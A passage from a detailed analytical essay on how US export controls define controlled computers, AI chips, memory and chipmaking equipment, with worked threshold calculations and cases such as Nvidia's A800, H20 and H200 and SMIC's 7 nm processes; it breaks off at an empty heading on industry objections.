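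The justification for 190,000 MTOPS was weaker. It rested on a prediction that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and it listed ten companies as suppliers. When GAO contacted the companies, only Unisys was making one. The Commerce Department had relied on information from the industry and had not formally studied foreign availability. Defense officials said that the market and the administration's view of what it could control had determined the figure. Machines at or below the new limit met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's military computing requirements. In effect, the government was still trying to follow the lower bound but no longer followed the upper one.

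GAO's position is unclear. In 2000 it called the controls ineffective because buyers could build clusters. In 2002 it criticised the government for relaxing them, partly because countries of concern had found clusters difficult to build. The State Department replied that clustering had made effective control impossible, while a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine. Both views are partly right, because how well a cluster can replace a single machine depends on the job. Clusters also took more work to run, since without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems by hand.

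The argument that controls gained time rests mainly on that extra work. A control can be useful even if it only makes a buyer pay more, wait longer or do without technical support. Goodman and colleagues judge that the Cold War controls were effective "beyond reasonable expectations", with few known cases of covert purchase. The Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, the most powerful computer that the Soviet Union put into series production, could do 94 million floating-point operations per second, while the American Cray-1 of 1976 had a peak of 160 million. Export controls don't fully explain this gap, because the Soviet electronics industry was also weak for other reasons.

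The record after the Cold War is more mixed. India received a Cray in 1986 on terms that barred its scientists from using it. Partly out of frustration with such conditions, Indian institutes built their own parallel computers from commercial chips, and by 1995 they had installed more than thirty machines of one series in India and abroad. Russia evaded US licensing to get sixteen IBM computers for its nuclear weapons centre at Sarov, then agreed after two years of negotiation to move them to a commercial computing centre. A Sun computer that reached a Chinese military research institute in 1997 was returned to the United States the same year. By early 2002 American officials had a backlog of about 700 checks on exported computers in China, so nobody could say how many other cases had gone undetected.

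Licensing put little burden on exporters at the top of the range. In 2001 the Commerce Department received sixteen licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. That supports keeping a high limit a little longer, but it doesn't justify the much lower limits of the 1990s, which affected far more ordinary trade.

### Weighted teraflops

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had succeeded CoCom, agreed to replace MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP). The United States adopted it in April 2006. Its unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), and the formula is:

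APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is the peak rate at which a processor can add and multiply numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions of operations per second. W is a weight, 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, as the classic Cray machines did.

The 32-processor server behind the 2002 limit used first-generation Itanium processors running at 800 MHz. Each completed four such operations per cycle, or 3.2 billion a second, so all 32 together completed 102.4 billion, or 0.1024 trillion. Multiplying by 0.3 gives about 0.031 WT. The first US limit was 0.75 WT, roughly 24 times as much. A vector machine with the same raw speed as the server would have been rated at 0.092 WT.

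The weights gave higher ratings to supercomputers designed for tightly linked calculations. But the formula adds processors together only if they share memory, so an ordinary network of separate computers still had no combined rating. The limit kept rising, to 3 WT in 2012, 8 in 2014, 12.5 in 2015, 16 in 2016 and 29 in 2018.

### What differs for AI chips

AI work mostly uses shorter numbers, often 16 bits or fewer, and APP ignores operations on them. Nvidia's H100 performs up to about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so it would rate around 20 WT, below the 2018 limit for a whole computer. At 16 bits it is about fifteen times as fast. Controlling the chip by speed required a different measure, which the United States introduced in 2022.

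A few companies design the leading AI chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them. People mention this concentrated supply more often than any other difference between AI chips and earlier computers. It matters, but supply was also concentrated in 1995, when nearly all the microprocessors in the world's parallel computers came from American companies or their licensees. Control failed then because the same processors went into workstations and personal computers, which dealers sold by the thousand or the million. The most powerful AI chips go mainly into data centres, so their makers have a better chance of knowing the buyers, at least until someone resells the chips.

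The amount of hardware needed has changed even more. In 1995, sixteen workstations could compete with a supercomputer on some jobs. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about twenty years for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so training a large model takes thousands of them. Buyers can still combine chips that each fall below a limit, but buying thousands of chips is harder to hide than buying a few extra processor boards.

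The upper bound may also behave differently for AI. The computing needed to design a particular aircraft falls over time, whereas developers have kept using more computing to train their most advanced models. A limit meant to keep a rival from matching the latest models can therefore rise as they advance, but a limit meant to deny a particular dangerous ability can't, because the computing needed for that ability falls, as it does for the aircraft.

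## Defining a controlled chip by its performance

In October 2022 the United States added entry 3A090 to its control list. It rates a single chip by how fast it works on the short numbers that the older computer limits ignored. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two conditions, and the entry covered only chips that met both:

- the chip's connections could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in total, adding both directions together and leaving out the links to its working memory;
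- its speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to at least 4,800.

The measure multiplies operations per second by bit length because most AI chips can do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits will often perform 600 trillion at 8 bits, and multiplying either figure, in trillions, by its bit length gives 4,800. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by quoting one format rather than another.

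The rule's stated aim was to limit China's access to computing for surveillance and military modernisation, including nuclear weapons work, but its numbers were based on Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models. The A100 scores 4,992, and its links carry 600 GB/s. In August 2022, before the rule came out, the government wrote to Nvidia to require licences for the A100, the newer H100 and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 on both measures.

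The first definition was also hard to calculate, so two competent engineers could disagree about a chip, which an objective parameter is supposed to prevent. It was based on "bit-manipulation operations". One exporter thought this term could cover any data processing, and another pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition of an operation. For circuits that do not run ordinary instructions, a technical note set the count at 2N − 1 operations each time a circuit combined N inputs. A unit that multiplies two numbers and adds a third has three inputs, so it performs five operations on a literal reading, but a datasheet would list two. Under the same notes, the bit length was that of the longest input or output. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits, so a literal reader could have doubled the A100's score to 9,984.

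### Total processing performance and performance density

The agency announced a replacement on 17 October 2023, to take effect a month later, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). It dropped the transfer-rate condition and introduced two new measures. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

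MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of 2 follows the datasheet convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is now that of the longest input to the multiplication, so the format of the running total no longer matters. An engineer adds up the performance of all the processing units on the chip and, if the chip supports several formats, uses the one with the highest result.

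Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100. That figure assumes the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers are zero. The rule uses the speed without this shortcut, 1,979 trillion, and multiplies it by 8 to get a TPP of 15,832.

The second measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area, in square millimetres, includes logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in all recent advanced processors, but not memory dies. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its performance density is 19.4.

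The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) used these measures to set two tiers. A chip belongs to a tier if it fits either of that tier's rows.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

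Officials added density because a buyer could otherwise get round a limit on TPP by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". Nvidia's L4, a small card for running trained models, is an example. Its TPP is only about 1,940, well under half the A100's, but its die is under 300 mm², which gives it a density of about 6.6 and puts it in the upper tier. Three L4s do more arithmetic than one A100, and under a limit on TPP alone, a Chinese company could have bought thousands of them.

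The tiers also differed in what an exporter had to do. Upper-tier chips for data centres needed a licence for China and for other countries that the US government considered a risk, and applications for China faced a presumption of denial. A lower-tier chip could go to China without a licence if the exporter notified the agency and received no objection within 25 days. The rules were less strict for chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

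The new definition was simpler, but the document announcing it contained an inconsistency. In reply to a public comment, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had kept the transfer-rate parameter, but neither paragraph of the revised entry contains it. Another exporter had asked how 3A090 fitted with adjusted peak performance, the older limit on whole computers. The bureau replied that the older formula combines the performance of multiple chips, while 3A090 applies to each chip separately. The same rule tightened the chip threshold but raised the limit for whole computers from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops to spare ordinary machines.

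### Seven chips under each test

The table applies the tests to seven data-centre chips, all made by Nvidia except AMD's MI325X. Speeds and bandwidths come from the manufacturers' specifications. The densities of the MI325X and B200 rest on estimated die sizes, but both chips exceed 4,800 TPP and would be in the upper tier at any density. The links column leaves out the slower connection to the host computer, but including it would not change any result.

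| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test | January 2026 review line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Covered | 3A090.a | Below |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | Not covered | 3A090.a | Below |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Covered | 3A090.a | Below |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Not covered | Not covered | Below |
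| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Covered | 3A090.a | Below |
| MI325X | 20,918 | about 9 | 896 | 6,000 | Covered | 3A090.a | Below |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 22 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Covered | 3A090.a | Above |

The 2026 threshold in the last column determines how officials review a licence application, not whether a chip needs a licence. Being below it is only one of several conditions.

### How Nvidia designed to the line

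The A800 came out about a month after the first rule. It was an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 GB/s and its computing performance unchanged. The rule covered only chips that met both its computing and link-speed conditions, so the slower links exempted the A800. Nvidia later modified the H100 in the same way and sold it in China as the H800.

Slower links make it harder to train a large model, but engineers can recover part of the loss. In its technical report on the V3 model (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek says it trained the model in about two months on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, a significant but manageable loss of computing capacity. By October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security had already acknowledged that chips outside the first definition could offer "nearly comparable" capability for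 training AI models.

Removing the transfer-rate condition brought the A800 and H800 straight into the upper tier. Nvidia responded with three more chips for China, and each came in just below a different number:

- the H20 has a TPP of 2,368, against a limit of 2,400;
- the L20 has a density of about 3.1, against a limit of 3.2;
- the L2, which uses the same die design as the L4, has a TPP of 1,544, against a limit of 1,600.

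The H20 also exposed a weakness in the density test. Nvidia appears to have started with the H100's large die and switched off much of its arithmetic circuitry. The idle circuits still count as die area, which lowers the density. With the same performance on a die of 740 mm² or less, the chip would have had a density of at least 3.2 and fallen into 3A090.b. The test is meant to catch small, efficient chips, so a manufacturer can stay under its threshold more easily by wasting silicon. The wasted silicon costs money, but evidently not enough to make the chip unprofitable.

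This kind of redesign was legal, because a published threshold defines what companies may sell. But the regulator can only guess which features matter most to buyers, whereas the manufacturer knows. Nvidia twice kept at full strength the features that the definition in force did not limit. With the A800, it reduced the speed of the links between chips and kept the arithmetic performance. With the H20, it reduced arithmetic performance, restored the links to 900 GB/s and fitted faster memory than the H100 had.

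### The entry for high-bandwidth memory

Until December 2024, the definition did not include memory. A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and advanced AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. Very few companies can make HBM. Without importing it, a Chinese company that designed a good processor would struggle to turn it into a competitive AI chip.

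The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* therefore added a third paragraph, 3A090.c. It covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a "memory bandwidth density" (the bandwidth of the stack or package divided by its area) above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, can deliver about 819 GB/s from roughly 120 mm², or nearly 7 GB/s per square millimetre. The GDDR6 memory on a typical graphics card delivers 64 to 80 GB/s from a package of about 170 mm², or less than 0.5 GB/s per square millimetre.

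This threshold is much better than those for processors. No product on general sale falls just below it, and the agency stated that every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. A manufacturer could get under the limit by making a slower stack, but the stack would lose most of the speed that makes HBM worth buying.

The paragraph does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, as long as processing is the main function of the combined product. Otherwise it would have covered every advanced AI chip twice. Because of this exemption, for about four months Nvidia could send China an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM attached without a licence, while a supplier needed one to send a stack of HBM alone.

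### The H20 in 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to the company's stock-market filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments that it could no longer use.

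Officials set the new limits by letter and left 3A090 unchanged, so the H20 still fell outside both tiers on the published list. According to press reports, the limits were 1,400 GB/s for memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s for link bandwidth, or 1,700 GB/s for the two combined. By August, Nvidia was reportedly preparing another chip for China, the RTX 6000D, with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s.

The letter had some of the qualities of a good definition, since memory bandwidth is as easy to specify as TPP. But its terms were not on the public list, so another manufacturer with a similar chip had to wait for its own letter or rely on newspaper reports.

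The policy did not last either. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. In August the administration agreed to allow sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and were discouraging companies from buying it. Within five months the H20 had gone from needing no licence, to being in effect banned, to being allowed in return for a share of the revenue. Its specifications had not changed, which suggests that the technical definition had little to do with the outcome.

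### The January 2026 review line

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has about 6.7 times the H20's TPP. The rule to carry this out appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. The H200 stayed in 3A090.a and still needed a licence. What changed was the review policy, which went from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with both:

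- a TPP of less than 21,000;
- a total DRAM bandwidth of less than 6,500 GB/s.

DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory, and HBM is one form of DRAM. The total covers memory inside and outside the chip's package, so a designer cannot lower it by moving memory out of the package. Memory reached over the chip's external links does not count if the applicant has already included it in the interconnect bandwidth, which the application must also state.

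The rule gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The MI325X's TPP of 20,918 is 0.4 per cent below the TPP limit, and its memory bandwidth is about 8 per cent below the bandwidth limit. The H200 is about a quarter below both limits. The B200, from the next major generation, exceeds the TPP limit by more than 70 per cent. Officials could have raised the TPP limit by several thousand without admitting the B200, but lowering it by 100 would have excluded the MI325X.

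The rule does not explain either number, and 21,000 is unlikely to have come from a study of military applications. The rule also has no counterpart to the upper and lower bounds that Goodman and colleagues worked out for computers in 1995. Officials most likely chose two products and set the threshold above them.

A presidential proclamation in the same week went further in this direction. It put a 25 per cent tariff on imports of chips in two narrow performance ranges, with exemptions for several domestic uses. The first range covered chips with a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 GB/s, which fits the H200. The second covered chips with a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and a memory bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 GB/s, which fits the MI325X. The ranges in effect list particular products. They make no sense as a technical criterion, because a faster chip with the same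 memory would have fallen outside them.

The review line is less extreme, because it is a ceiling and applies to any company's chip. Using numbers instead of names also means that Nvidia could not bring a faster chip under the policy by calling it an H200, and that an independent laboratory can test samples against the declared specification before shipment. The line is therefore a technical criterion in form, but officials seem to have picked its values to match particular products, much as the 2022 definition was based on the A100. It will probably become outdated in the same way, since the reason for choosing 21,000 disappears once the H200 and MI325X are no longer the chips under consideration.

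The conditions attached to the performance limits address redesigned chips better than the limits themselves do. China's total purchases of a chip, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped of that chip to American customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to those customers, it could export up to 300,000 to China. A chip made only for China, as the A800 was, would have no American sales, so none could be exported. The applicant must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch.

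The applicant must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. These tests concern supply rather than how dangerous a chip is, and an outsider cannot check them from a datasheet. The rule's summary also limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule appeared. The detailed requirements contain no cut-off date, so it is unclear whether a chip launched in 2027 with a TPP of 20,000 would qualify.

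### What peak arithmetic leaves out

Supporters of the 2023 definition can point to smuggling as evidence that it covered the right chips. While the A800 and H800 were legal, Chinese companies had little reason to pay a smuggler for an A100 or H100. Once the 2023 definition restricted those two chips as well, smuggling grew. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even the low end of that wide range implies that buyers wanted something the legal chips lacked.

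That is easy to believe for training. An H100 does 6.7 times as much arithmetic per second as an H20, so the same training run would need nearly seven times as many H20s, plus the buildings, power and networking to support them.

Nvidia still redesigned chips to stay legally outside the controls after 2023. It sold $4.6 billion worth of one such chip, the H20, in the quarter when the government's letter arrived, nearly all of it before the licence requirement took effect. The H20 is faster than the H100 for some inference work, so these customers were not making do with a bad chip.

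This follows from how a language model produces text. It generates one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, or 70 gigabytes. With a single user, memory bandwidth sets the maximum speed:

- H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 = about 57 tokens per second
- H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 = about 48 tokens per second

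Each token takes about 140 billion operations, two for every parameter. At 57 tokens per second, the H20 performs 8 trillion operations per second, under 3 per cent of its 8-bit peak. Its low TPP makes no difference here because the arithmetic units spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

The H100 has the advantage when a chip serves many users at once. The chip can read the weights once and use them to produce a token for everyone in the batch, so the arithmetic grows with the number of users while the reading of weights stays the same. On the same figures, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users, when it produces roughly 2,100 tokens per second. The H100 reaches its limit at about 295 users and 14,000 tokens per second. Real systems do worse because the chip also has to read stored data about each user's conversation, which takes up memory bandwidth and space. Long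 conversations therefore favour the H20. Reading a long prompt favours the H100, since the chip can process many tokens together.

TPP ignores memory, so it underrates the H20 for long conversations and small batches. It is still a reasonable guide for large batches and for training. The agency mainly had training in mind in 2023, but the distinction between training and inference has become less clear since then. Developers now train models partly by having them generate many attempted solutions and rewarding the good ones, and generating those attempts is inference.

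The H100 and H200 have the same TPP and the same density, so no version of 3A090 up to 2023 could distinguish between them. But the H200 has 43 per cent more memory bandwidth, and on the single-user calculation it would produce about 69 tokens per second, compared with 48 for the H100.

Officials could add limits on memory bandwidth and link bandwidth to the public entry and control any chip that exceeded any one limit. That rule would have covered both the A800 and the H20. It would also have covered a good deal of ordinary equipment, since network chips move data very fast while doing little arithmetic, and Nvidia's best gaming card of 2025 exceeds the memory bandwidth limit reported from the H20 letter. A combined score would be more selective, but officials would have to decide how much TPP each gigabyte per second is worth, and the right conversion rate depends on the AI model and the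 number of users.

For now the government uses memory bandwidth when it reviews licences and TPP when it adds up the performance of multiple chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access to data centres sets its threshold at 12 million aggregate TPP (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A data centre reaches that threshold with about 758 H100s or the same number of H200s, although the H200s could serve considerably more users.

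## Defining an advanced chip factory by technology node

Limits on exported chips achieve little if the buyer can make equivalent chips at home. In October 2022 the United States therefore also restricted what suppliers could send to advanced chip factories in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote these end-use controls to cover factories that produce any of three types of "advanced-node" chip. It used a technology node, the name of a generation of chip manufacturing, such as "7 nm", to define two of the types.

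### Why "7 nm" is not a length

Engineers once named each chip generation, or node, after its half-pitch, which is half the distance from one metal line to the next. The dimensions later shrank more slowly, but companies kept choosing names with smaller numbers. Intel's "22 nm" process of 2011 had a half-pitch of 40 nm, transistor gates 26 nm long and fins 8 nm wide. By the old definition, the "5 nm" chips of 2020 belonged to an 18 nm node, as EDACafe (2020) reported from that year's industry roadmap.

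The names are also a poor guide to how one company's process compares with another's. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on its third-generation "7 nm" process. The closest metal lines were 32.5 nm apart, compared with 36 nm on Intel's latest laptop chips, which are made on a process called 18A (18 angstroms, or 1.8 nm). SMIC looks slightly ahead on this measure, but its process trails Intel's by 38 per cent on transistor density, according to Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab*.

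Moore's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology* describes a proposal by some engineers to replace node names with three densities: the numbers of logic transistors, memory cells, and connections between processor and memory per square millimetre. US officials have since adopted a similar density measure for one type of memory, but they still use a node name for processors.

### The legal definitions

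| Date | Logic chips | NAND memory | DRAM memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Non-planar transistors, or a node of 16/14 nm or less | 128 layers or more | Half-pitch of 18 nm or less |
| December 2024 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Cell area under 0.0019 µm², or density above 0.288 gigabits per mm² |
| January 2025 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Cell area under 0.0026 µm², or density above 0.20 gigabits per mm², or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

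For logic chips, which process data, the regulations define "16/14 nm" by referring to a chart in an industry roadmap, IRDS's *More Moore* (2016). *More Moore* notes that chipmakers have no consensus on how to name nodes, but it lists the spacing of gates and metal lines expected in each generation, which a factory can compare with its own process.

The other half of the logic test, which asks whether a chip's transistors are non-planar, is much better. A planar transistor lies flat in the silicon, while a non-planar one has a raised fin or a gate that wraps around its channel. An engineer with an electron microscope can see which type a chip has, and a company can't change the result by renaming its process. The test covers Intel's 22 nm process of 2011, which has fins, although its name would put it outside the 16/14 nm limit.

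NAND is the memory in phones and solid-state drives. Manufacturers increase its capacity by stacking more layers of cells, and an engineer can count the layers in a cross-section. In 2016 the roadmap reported that 64-layer chips were just entering volume production and expressed optimism that 128 layers would be possible.

Officials had the most trouble with DRAM. The area of a DRAM cell is usually six times the square of the half-pitch, so a half-pitch of 18 nm gives a cell of 6 × 18² = 1,944 nm², or about 0.0019 µm². In December 2024 officials wrote that area into the definition, along with a matching density. They soon found that the roadmap's figures described a theoretical model and that the cells in memory sold as 18 nm were larger, so the new definition missed some of the memory it was meant to cover.

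The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected this six weeks later. The new cell area corresponds to a half-pitch of about 20.8 nm by the same six-square formula. The difference mattered for CXMT, China's leading DRAM manufacturer, which by early 2025 had a chip on the market that stored 16 gigabits on a die of about 67 mm². Its density of 0.24 gigabits per mm² is below the December density limit and above the January one.

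The January rule also added the test for through-silicon vias, which are vertical wires that pass through a die. HBM needs thousands of them to connect its stacked dies, so this test can identify a die intended for HBM even if its cells are large. The rule also corrected an explanatory note that had used "gigabytes" instead of "gigabits", an eightfold error.

For a stack of dies, the regulations divide the total capacity by the stack's footprint. Four old dies of 0.1 gigabits per mm² each would together have a density of 0.4, twice the limit. On a literal reading, ordinary stacked phone memory could count as advanced even if every die in it came from an old process.

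### Lithography scanners and the 45 nm limit

A factory's equipment limits what it can make, so the control list also covers that equipment. The most important machine is the lithography scanner, which uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Entry 3B001 covers every scanner with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which includes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that leading factories use. China has never been able to import EUV scanners and relies on older deep-ultraviolet machines with a wavelength of exactly 193 nm. The best of these are immersion scanners, which have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer.

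For 193 nm machines, the exporter calculates a minimum resolvable feature:

minimum resolvable feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and in the best immersion scanners it is 1.35. K reflects how far a factory can push the optics, and a lower K means finer patterns. The entry covers machines that can print features of 45 nm or less. The Wassenaar Arrangement's list sets K at 0.35, and the United States used that value too until October 2023, when it switched to 0.25. The same immersion scanner gives two different results:

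- with K at 0.35, 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 = 50.0 nm, so the entry does not cover it;
- with K at 0.25, 193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 = 35.7 nm, so the entry can cover it.

At 0.35, a scanner would have needed a numerical aperture of 1.50 to reach 45 nm. Water immersion cannot exceed about 1.44, so the old formula excluded every immersion scanner of this kind. At 0.25, an aperture of 1.08 is enough. Dry scanners, which have no water layer, reach only about 0.93, which gives 52 nm, so the formula now separates immersion machines from dry ones. The new value is also easier to defend, because 0.25 is the physical limit for printing regular lines in a single exposure.

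Factories can go beyond that limit by splitting a pattern across several exposures. A feature of 35.7 nm means lines about 71 nm apart. SMIC's closest lines are 32.5 nm apart, less than half that distance, so splitting the pattern in two would not be enough. Each step must line up with the earlier ones, and small errors can ruin the chip.

The entry therefore has a second condition, "dedicated chuck overlay", which is the alignment error between two patterns printed by the same machine. Scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less are in 3B001. Those above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm are in a separate entry, 3B993, with its own licensing rules. Like the chip thresholds, the 1.50 nm limit falls between two products. ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of these machines, specifies 1.4 nm for its NXT:2000i and 1.6 nm for the older NXT:1980Di.

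A factory could buy a scanner just outside the limits and upgrade it later, much as customers in the 1990s added processor boards to small servers. In January 2025 officials placed controls on parts, software and technology that bring a scanner's resolution and overlay within the limits. They also controlled anything designed to raise a controlled scanner's output by more than 1 per cent.

Other machines have similar pairs of limits. One type of etching machine is in 3B001 if its wafer holder has at least 20 separately heated zones and its gas valves switch in under 300 milliseconds. The corresponding limits for 3B993 are 10 zones and 500 milliseconds. These parameters are objective, but only a specialist could check them.

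### SMIC's 7 nm chips

SMIC was shipping its first 7 nm-class chips in 2022 and later reached a third process generation without EUV lithography. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the third generation in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone. SMIC calls these processes N+1, N+2 and N+3 instead of naming them in nanometres, according to ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance* (2026).

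The transistors in all three generations have fins, so the non-planar test has covered SMIC's advanced factories throughout. A definition that relied only on node names would have invited an argument about what N+3 means. The definition is also very broad. It treats a factory that makes 14 nm chips the same as one that makes N+3 chips, so SMIC could advance by several generations without changing its legal status.

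The equipment controls came too late to prevent this. SMIC made N+3 chips partly with machines it had bought before 2022 and partly with Chinese ones, according to 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. The US formula did not cover immersion scanners until October 2023.

The controls seem to have made production harder. Ahmad and Wagner found that SMIC's N+3 process matches the density of N6, TSMC's improved 7 nm process, but is more complex, less energy-efficient and harder to control. A TechInsights analyst expected many of the chips to be defective and judged N+3 "substantially less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, says Chinese logic chips perform at 7 nm and 5 nm levels. The teardowns are better evidence about the manufacturing process, though Xie is right that buyers care about the performance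 of the whole system.

By late 2026 China was constrained mainly in how many 7 nm chips it could make. SMIC was still the country's only 7 nm-class foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), and it was using 93.7 per cent of its total capacity in the second quarter, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes fifteen Chinese AI chip companies competing for its 7 nm lines. The controls have had more success in limiting how many 7 nm chips China can make than in preventing it from making them at all, which they failed to do.

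Chinese memory manufacturers have also continued to advance. *Fab Tracker October 2025* (2025) reports that YMTC was producing 232-layer NAND in volume by 2025 and had begun to increase production of a 294-layer version. It predicts that US restrictions on tools will make it difficult for the company to exceed 300 layers. In September 2026, CXMT announced mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM (Ma, *China's chip push gains momentum*, 2026).

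### The foundry presumption

Chinese companies can also order advanced chips from foundries abroad. A foundry knows which process it is using but may not know how fast the finished chip will be, because the customer may lie or the contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the design. In 2024 the press reported that a die TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, matched one inside a Huawei AI processor.

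US officials told foundries in October 2023 to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. They later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the 3A090 limits. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors and pay another company to combine them in one package.

Since January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to start from the opposite assumption. When they export a logic chip that meets the 16/14 nm or non-planar test, they must presume that it belongs in 3A090.a, the upper tier, and that its designer means it for data centres. They then need a licence wherever 3A090.a requires one, unless they can rebut the presumption in one of three ways:

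1. A trusted designer states the chip's TPP and performance density, and these fall below the 3A090.a limits. The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. Unlisted designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries also qualified as "authorized" until 13 April 2026. Since then they have had to apply for approval, and they keep the status for only 180 days after applying.
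2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and confirms that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An approved packaging company confirms the same thing. The first list had 24 of these.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text has no figure for 2028, so on a literal reading the limit drops back to 30 billion that year.

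The quickest way to estimate a chip's transistor count is to multiply the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per mm², a 250 mm² die has at most 25 billion and passes. By the same estimate, two such dies in one package have 50 billion and fail. A 16 nm process fits only about 30 million per mm², and a scanner cannot print a die much larger than 850 mm² in one exposure. A single 16 nm die therefore has at most about 26 billion transistors and always passes.

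Transistor count is easier for a foundry to verify than TPP, but it is only a rough proxy. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832, or about 198 per billion transistors. A smaller chip with the same ratio and 29 billion transistors would have a TPP of roughly 5,700, above the 3A090.a limit of 4,800. The chip would still belong in 3A090.a, but the foundry would no longer have to presume that it does.

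In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed these routes, leaving fewer ways to rebut the presumption when the designer is in a place where advanced AI chips need an export licence. The rule also added Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries to those places. The agency wants more oversight of companies from certain countries that order advanced chips from foundries elsewhere. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and their remaining options depend on where they or their parent companies are based.

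This closes a loophole, since a shell company in Singapore could have ordered dies just under the limit. But it also makes the rule less technical, because two designers can order identical chips and face different requirements depending on where their parent companies are based. The presumption began as a way to check a chip's properties and now works partly as an end-use control.

### Objections from industry

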